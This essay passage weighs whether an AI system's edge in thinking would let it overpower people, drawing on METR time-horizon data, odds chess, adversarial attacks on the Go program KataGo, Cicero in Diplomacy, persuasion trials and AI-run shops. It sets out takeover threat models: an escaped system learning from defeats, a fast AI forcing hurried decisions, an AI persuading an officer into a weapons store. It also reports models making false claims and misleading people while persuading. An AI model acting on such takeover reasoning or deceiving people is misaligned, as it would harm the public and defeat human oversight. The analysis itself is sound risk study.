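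These results fit a modest link between intelligence and success. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and both follow a bell curve. People three standard deviations above the mean in success, about one in 740, would average only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, an IQ of about 114. The Swedish executives are close to that.

The same numbers are very weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. If the straight line continued, a mind 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence would be six above average in success, a level only about one person in a billion reaches. If the managers' curve continued instead, the same mind would be a very poor leader. Nobody has data that could show which is right, and both may be wrong.

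Grace considers the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. She answers that human abilities vary widely, at least in chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst. This does not show that the human range includes anything like a superintelligence. Also, no person in these studies could work at 20 times human speed or make copies of themselves.

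In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that power depends more on "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you" than on clever scheming. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Patel thinks intelligence matters more to groups than to individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that average IQ is closely related to how well nations do. Other researchers dispute the quality of the national IQ data, and wealth may raise test scores through better schools and food.

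Patel expects automated companies to win through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, fairly suggesting that intelligence can be necessary for power without being enough. Another reader noted that a single AI system is already a group, because it can copy itself.

### Permission, trust and the pace of change

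Much of what people can do depends on what others let them do. Grace points out that AI systems can't vote or hold office, and that if one writes a brilliant advertisement, the system's owner gets the money. People may also hesitate to employ a system whose aims they can't check. She doesn't see why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh all these disadvantages. She still considers catastrophe from AI a reasonable concern, but not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

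Kapoor and colleagues apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. Two of them had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. One of their examples is a program that the medical software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the signs the program relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

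They don't treat such obstacles as permanent. If clinical trials slow down new medicines, they ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same.

This evidence is mostly about useful products, and a hostile system would not always face the same delays. Rules and customs slow down only those who follow them or who need the cooperation of people who do. A company has to wait for approval before it sells a drug, for example, but a criminal would not. Physical limits slow everyone, though, and a weapon that has never worked in a test may not work in an attack, whoever designed it.

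Williams shares much of this scepticism, but he thinks the people he affectionately calls crazy are right about the direction AI is heading. In his view, the best sceptical arguments show at most that these people are wrong about speed and scale. AI may improve itself more slowly than they expect, and superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful. He also notes that sceptics have a poor record of predicting what AI can do. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent past results gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won one in July 2025.

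Williams is right about most of these arguments. The bottlenecks that Amdahl's law describes slow a project without stopping it, and governments can change the rules for clinical trials. The limits on prediction are permanent, but they concern how powerful a system could become. In a struggle between an AI and people, though, the system's speed and power could decide the outcome. If it needed ten years of experiments before it could act, people would have ten years to notice. A system only somewhat cleverer than people would have to beat them without money, legal rights or anyone's trust, unless it could first persuade someone to provide them.

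## Where AI systems already outthink people and where they do not

The more an AI system can outthink the people who oppose it, the less they can rely on its lack of money, legal rights and trust to protect them. Researchers have begun to measure how AI and people compare on particular tasks. But some critics doubt that anyone can say whether a machine is smarter than people overall, because they aren't convinced that "smarter" has a clear meaning.

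### What "smarter" means

Kaplan, writing in Persuasion, calls intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in 1983 that people have several intelligences, including linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal ones. Kaplan also distrusts tests, because a machine that passes the bar exam has mostly shown that it can recall the law, and a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. Pinker, whose objection is narrower, told Alexander that every intelligent system is a mechanism suited to some problems and not others. If so, a single ranking of people and machines leaves out most of what matters about them.

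Alexander thinks his argument needs only the everyday meaning of "intelligence", by which GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3. A reader of Kaplan's article made a similar point by asking whether Kaplan denied that AI was improving at programming, writing and mathematics at the same time.

AI systems are now better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others, so whether they outthink people depends on what "outthink" means. Fitness is similar. Someone who runs faster, lifts more and tires later than everyone else at the gym is clearly the fittest person there, and we need a definition of fitness only when one person runs fastest and another lifts most.

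Even when we can rank AI systems by ability, we may not be able to say how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which always means the same amount of warming. One more point on a test might reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. We can therefore say that GPT-6 is more capable than GPT-3, but not how many times more capable. Similarly, "AI is improving exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone names the measure.

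### Whether abilities rise together

Alexander also makes a stronger claim, that different mental abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists found this pattern by giving many people several tests and noticing that those who did well on one usually did well on the others. The general factor, or *g*, is the single score that best accounts for this overlap. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the best single score captures this share of the total variation:

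(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

If each pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.5, one number can capture 62.5% of the differences between people's scores, compared with 25% if the tests were uncorrelated, the same share as a single test captures alone.

Alexander suggests that the similar pattern in animals may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models and needed three factors to describe their results: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the *Epoch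 Capabilities Index*, which is useful only if the scores mostly rise and fall together.

These findings count against Kaplan's view that comparisons are pointless, but a general factor can appear even if skills develop separately. Among children aged five to fifteen, taller children tend to have larger vocabularies because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models have more computing power, more data and more practice at whatever the popular tests measure, so their scores would rise together even if every skill needed separate work. Alexander observes that new skills often appeared without specific training, which is some evidence against this explanation, but companies reveal too little about their training for outsiders to be sure.

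A general factor among AI models also needn't match the one among people. A person who could prove a famous theorem could almost certainly tell whether a proposed experiment was worth running. We can't assume the same of an AI model, so we need to test each ability separately.

### Mathematics

The clearest examples of machines outthinking people come from mathematics. One is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which, as Williams notes, others have independently verified. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It describes where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) thin out very regularly. Mathematicians have a formula, the logarithmic integral, that estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*. If Riemann was right, then for any *x* above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

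√*x* × ln(*x*) / 8π

About 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate misses by fewer than 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver is given a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and has to find values that satisfy all of them. With *n* unknowns there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. According to the hypothesis, better methods could replace the 2 with a smaller number, but the time needed in the worst cases would always grow exponentially.

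In the new methods, the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Such a result can have little practical value. A method that took 2^√*n* steps, for example, would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 unknowns, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to run. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

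The 3-SAT result is better evidence of what AI can do alone, because a mathematician took part in the Riemann proof. It also contradicted an assumption many experts relied on, so the model can't simply have repeated their beliefs. Both proofs required long and original reasoning, as did the Navier–Stokes result in September.

But people had already chosen the problems and stated them exactly. Solving them required no measurements, materials or permission, and a computer can check every step of such a proof. A plan to overpower a government would have none of these advantages.

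### Diagnosis and forecasting

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated medical cases. They had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

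The second comparison is more informative because generalists would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists. An advantage of 33 percentage points on typical cases is still very large. But the simulation made some things easier for both sides, since every case had a known answer and no one had to examine a patient or persuade a frightened one to have a biopsy.

A forecaster has to answer before anyone knows the result, which is closer to what a plotter would need to do. Researchers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and perfect forecasts score 0. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of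 prediction. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The people were slightly ahead at the time, but models have improved a great deal since. Neither score is close to zero, so an AI system that matched the best human forecasters would still be wrong often enough to disrupt a long plan.

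### The length of task AI can finish

Mathematics, diagnosis and forecasting are each scored differently, which makes it hard to see an overall trend. METR addresses this by measuring tasks by how long they take people, a method Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It does not measure how long the model works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

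METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six tries at every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. A model with *a* = 6 and *b* = 0.75 has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes, or just over four hours, and an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes.

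A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed at some and consistently fail at others. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, compares how quickly the horizon doubled on the original tasks and on a larger set:

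| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress has sped up on both sets. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, and METR added much longer tasks. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with a little over three for doubling every seven months.

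### How far to trust the curve

The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take them eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 hours to 66.

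*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October, two Berkeley statisticians dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes were barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A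 rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the straight line. If there were another flat stretch, a small improvement could raise the horizon sharply.

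Cotra, who works at METR, gives a reason to expect something like that. Five people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug, but a project that takes months usually consists of shorter jobs. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of any length by dividing them up. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a big project well requires understanding the whole, and the division might itself take months.

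METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could do every eight-hour job. METR's test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The people it times also know little about each project, like new hires or freelancers, according to METR, so they take longer than someone who knows the project well.

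### Tests of judgement

For its November update, METR also set tasks that a computer can't grade automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

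METR's researchers also compare the designs with a minimum standard. A year earlier they rated the models' work "clearly below the bar", but they now rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Since the staff still found no design useful, the bar must be fairly low. The scores also depend on the researchers' taste, so a strange idea that would have worked might be rejected.

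AI companies see similar unevenness in their own work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), even though programming is supposed to be AI's strength.

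Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, considers this sort of evidence far more informative than METR's chart. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best AI systems had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September by METR's measure. He says this is 133 times what OpenAI found on its own employees' tasks and 177 times what Google found. By those ratios, AI could reliably do only about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

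The gap is real, but the ratios probably exaggerate it. Employees know their projects, so they might need much less time for a job that would take METR's freelancers two hours. Naam also lists the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody can meet 15% of the requests at a company, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, but an employee's badly worded request still counts as a failure.

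### Why checkable tasks advance faster

Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can easily grade a million attempts at a proof or a program, but no one can do the same for ideas for research projects, because each might take months to try and experts might then disagree about whether it had worked. Epoch AI found that the measures on which AI progress has sped up mostly involve programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

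Automatic checking also helps after training. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and a checker can recognise a correct solution, then 100 independent attempts will produce at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

An AI system that is wrong 19 times in 20 can still be excellent at proofs, because it can produce a hundred attempts and a checker can pick out a correct one. The same system can be useless for advice, where there is no checker and someone has to find the good answer among the hundred.

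This gap may last. Judgement about research, business or war comes from experience in which results arrive late and have many causes, and computers can't speed up events to produce more of it. Kapoor, whose own agents wrote AI research papers that expert reviewers rejected, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. But the scarcity of this experience can't be an absolute barrier, because human experts learn judgement from it too. AI may still need many more examples than people do to learn the same thing.

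Others expect judgement to improve as the checkable skills have, but later. They can point to the rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar within a year. Human experts can also grade judgement, and companies can train models on those grades, although this costs more than checking answers with a program.

The delay could also shrink if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that it does, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate of a doubled pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of this evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers.

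One year of improvement on one kind of task is not enough to show whether AI's weakness in judgement is a delay or a lasting limit, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in judgement to remain hard to establish. A delay seems more likely for work that an expert can grade in an afternoon, such as designing tests. A lasting limit is more plausible for decisions that arise only once and take years to show results. Both seizing power and preventing a seizure would involve many decisions of that kind.

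### Failed predictions about AI's limits

When people have named something AI can't do, a model has often done it soon afterwards. Besides his guess about the trophies, Pinker said in 2023 that models then couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Lewis would object that this prediction has no definite meaning without a measure, but it was wrong if the measure is METR's time horizon.

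Experts on AI have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low.

Forecasters have erred in both directions, however. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Cotra's revised guess in March was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, but by November GPT-6 Astra had reached only a working week. Naam calculates that the forecast "AI 2027" implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", did better with a 2021 scenario about the years up to 2026, which Williams notes has held up surprisingly well.

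A single surprise proves little about a forecaster. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 could still have been well calibrated, since about one in 43 events with that probability should happen. But AI's medal should shift some trust towards people who thought it more likely, such as anyone who gave it a 20% chance, nearly nine times as high. If the same people are repeatedly surprised in the same direction, bad luck becomes a poor explanation.

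These failed predictions are strong evidence against the idea that language models are the wrong kind of system to reason, since the models now do what critics said they could not. They don't show that AI has no limits. Most were about problems with checkable answers, where progress has been fastest. A sceptic whose predictions failed there should hesitate before declaring another exam or theorem out of reach. We can infer much less about whether an AI system could tell which general will obey an order, because nobody has tested a prediction about that kind of judgment.

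## Whether better thinking wins contests against people

People have played games against AI systems, argued with them, worked for them and tried to cheat them, so there is evidence about how much an advantage in thinking helps against someone who resists. The evidence ranges from chess, which has fixed rules, to a café in Stockholm whose customers can stay away.

### Chess with pieces missing

The Elo formula for chess ratings predicted that Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. Counting a draw as half a point, the formula predicts that a player with a rating lead of 200 will score about 76% of the points, with a lead of 400 about 91%, and with a lead of 800 about 99%.

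The formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system acting against people would probably start with much less. Odds chess is a better comparison, because the stronger player gives up a piece before the game begins. The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have trained versions of it for such games.

The special training made a large difference. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives Komodo Dragon's record as the best earlier result by a program playing official matches without one of its knights. Komodo Dragon is far stronger than any grandmaster at ordinary chess, but without the knight it won 3 games against grandmasters, drew 8 and lost 10. Leela's new version then played the grandmaster Alex Lenderman without a knight and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

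Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's highest-rated players, has played the chess engine Leela at three handicaps. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Nakamura lost heavily when Leela started without a knight, lost less heavily when it started without a rook, and drew when it started without its queen. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela on his home computers, later offered $300 to the first titled player to beat it over 30 games when it gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

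| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (about a minute each) | Drew |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | Slow (90 minutes or more each) | Won 22–9 |

The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The people competed for prize money and had plenty of time, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. Leela scored 71% of the points, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 155 over opponents with an average rating of 2166. So without a rook it played about as well as a person rated 2321, slightly above the 2300 needed for the title of FIDE Master.

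In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela played almost 600 points better than that with the same handicap. The Leela Chess Zero team estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela if it started without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 would if it started without a knight. If so, the Elo formula predicts that Nakamura, who is rated about 2800, would score 91% in slow games at rook odds, compared with the 32% he scored in blitz.

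People who start with more material use it far better when they have time to think. In a real conflict, a fast AI system would therefore gain by forcing its opponents into quick decisions, while the opponents would benefit from slowing the conflict down.

Leela wins these games by avoiding exchanges. Kaufman explains that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. It also keeps the position so complicated that people eventually overlook something. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

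Chess beginners learn that a rook is worth 5 of an army's 39 points (about 13%), a queen 9 (about 23%) and a knight 3 (about 8%). The best players would probably beat the chess engine Leela in slow games even if it started only a knight down. An AI system without soldiers, factories or territory would start much further behind.

Skill can make up for a bigger disadvantage against weaker opponents, however. In blitz, people need to be almost as strong as an international master just to break even against Leela when it starts without its queen. Governments have no experts at resisting AI takeovers, since nobody has ever had to do it. But Komodo's results suggest that an AI system that hasn't practiced winning from a weak position would also do worse than its general ability would predict.

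### A blind spot in Go

In Go, people have beaten a superhuman program in even games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo did not learn during these games, so the attacker could keep trying until it found a strategy that worked. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of games, although it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

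In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then slowly surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. The method also worked against other Go programs.

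KataGo's developers tried to repair the flaw by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others: training KataGo against a series of new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. The repairs helped against the old attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three repaired programs. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

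These studies are good evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness people can exploit. An Elo rating can't reveal such a weakness, because it summarises results against ordinary opponents. The studies also make it harder to assume that a superintelligence would have no such weaknesses, since Go programs had been superhuman for years before anyone found this one.

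But people found the flaw only because they had a copy of KataGo that never changed and could lose to it as often as they liked. An AI company has the same advantage over a system on its own computers, so it can look for weaknesses before the system does any harm. People fighting a system that had escaped and was learning from its defeats would have far fewer chances to find them.

### Bluffing and alliances

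Poker is a better test of deception than chess or Go because players can't see each other's cards. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands one-on-one against four professionals. It won by about $1.77 million in chips, or $14.70 a hand, with the larger compulsory bet set at $100.

A poker program can bluff well without reading faces. Suppose a player bets as much as is already in the pot. The opponent has to risk one pot to win two, so calling breaks even if one in three of these bets is a bluff. If the player bluffs exactly that often, the opponent gains nothing by calling more or folding more. Libratus worked out strategies of this kind, for a game far more complicated than this example, by playing against itself.

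The professionals met in the evenings to compare notes on Libratus's weaknesses. Overnight, Libratus calculated better answers to the bets they had been using, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next, a problem KataGo's opponents never faced.

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues announced a program for Stratego, a war game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. It played far better than the best human players. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier projects had spent millions without reaching that level.

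Unlike these games, Diplomacy requires allies. Seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so any of them can break a promise. In 2022 researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 online games against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

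Cicero combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planning program that predicted the other players' moves. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games to find out which part accounted for its wins. They concluded that Cicero outplayed people mainly through better tactics, and that people were still better at deceiving and persuading one another.

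Diplomacy is the best evidence from games that an AI system can win where it needs people's cooperation. It also shows that a system good enough at planning doesn't need to be the best talker. But the players had to cooperate with someone, since nobody can win Diplomacy alone, and the messages were mostly about moves on a small map. The players also had no reason to think one of the seven was a machine. A government that suspected a takeover could refuse to negotiate at all.

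### Changing people's minds

An AI system that could persuade almost anyone would need few resources of its own, because it could use other people's. Several trials have compared AI systems with human persuaders, mostly by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, had 900 Americans debate a social or political question for ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4. Some of the persuaders also received a few facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political party. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more by 81%, compared with a human debater who had no such facts. Odds of 1.81 to 1 are the same as a probability of

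1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 64%

so GPT-4 did better in about 64% of the comparisons that one side won. Without the facts, it was not clearly better than people. Salvi and colleagues asked for opinions immediately after the debate, so they could not tell how long the change lasted.

Other comparisons have been closer. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people read arguments or chatted over Telegram in Hebrew about public policy, and their opinions changed by similar amounts whether the arguments came from a person or a language model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the available studies and found no clear overall difference between models and people.

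The results varied widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues attribute 82% of this variation to the model, the conversation's design and the subject together. But none of the three had a clear effect by itself, and with so few studies, a combination of factors can fit the results well by chance.

The largest trials of AI persuasion, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. They show best how AI persuades, though they do not compare AI with people. A conversation with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short message by the same model. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, opinions moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed.

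About 36% to 42% of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained a month later. If the same share of the strongest effect lasted, it would shrink from 16 points to about six.

The models could persuade people without much information about them. Tailoring arguments to individuals added less than a point. Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions to use particular methods increased it by up to 27%. The models were most persuasive when they used many facts and pieces of evidence in a conversation, but they also made more false claims when they did this. In the most persuasive version, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

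Salvi and colleagues found that personal information mattered more, but Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants, so their estimate deserves more weight. It counts against the idea that an AI system will find each person's hidden psychological weakness. A system that can keep giving a great many arguments is a less mysterious danger, and people can defend themselves against it by checking the claims or listening to someone else, though participants in these trials heard only one side.

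People lose nothing by changing an answer on a 100-point scale. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to testing whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. More than 1,200 Americans took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader tried to lead them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. Some persuaders were people who could earn a bonus for succeeding, and others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

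The quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 68% of the time and the human persuaders' advice about 60% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they followed Claude 46% of the time and people 35% of the time, and so earned less. Claude was clearly more persuasive, even when misleading people who had a reason to be careful. But its advantage shrank as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders stayed about as effective.

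The quiz takers also didn't know that the advice was against their interests, and they lost a little money because they believed something false. An officer who lets a stranger into a weapons store knows that he could go to prison. The stranger would have to make the officer willing to take that risk, or deceive him about something he has strong reasons to check and can check with colleagues.

Election studies come a little closer to testing real decisions. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk with models that favoured one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. Shifts of that size could decide a close election if they reached enough people and lasted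 until the vote, but very few participants changed sides.

All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well be more persuasive. The trials don't show how much more persuasive models could become. Even the best human campaigners struggle to persuade most people, so there may not be much room for improvement in a ten-minute conversation. A system that talked with someone every day for a year would have many more opportunities to persuade them, but none of these trials tested that.

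### Running a shop

Someone who runs a business deals with customers who want to pay less, suppliers who want to charge more and workers who want to go home early. These people all have their own interests, though none of them is an enemy. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put several agents in charge of real businesses.

In 2025 Andon Labs helped Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a Claude model. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the model into selling them cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal, well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the model follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

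The model still fell for simple tricks. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the shop's chief executive, which was a second AI agent. It then announced that a human colleague named Mihir had won the job. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until someone mentioned that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters got access to a version of the shopkeeper, they talked it into giving away all its stock.

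Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which makes them bargain like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the failures show less about how well AI can negotiate than about what its makers trained it to prioritize. A system that prioritized getting its way might be much harder to cheat. But believing in an election for which nobody has evidence is a failure of judgement, and a tougher negotiator could make the same mistake.

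In one of its next, larger projects, Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who visited about five months later and found no other customers, an odd mixture of goods and only $60,000 left. The store's clerk sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna also fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

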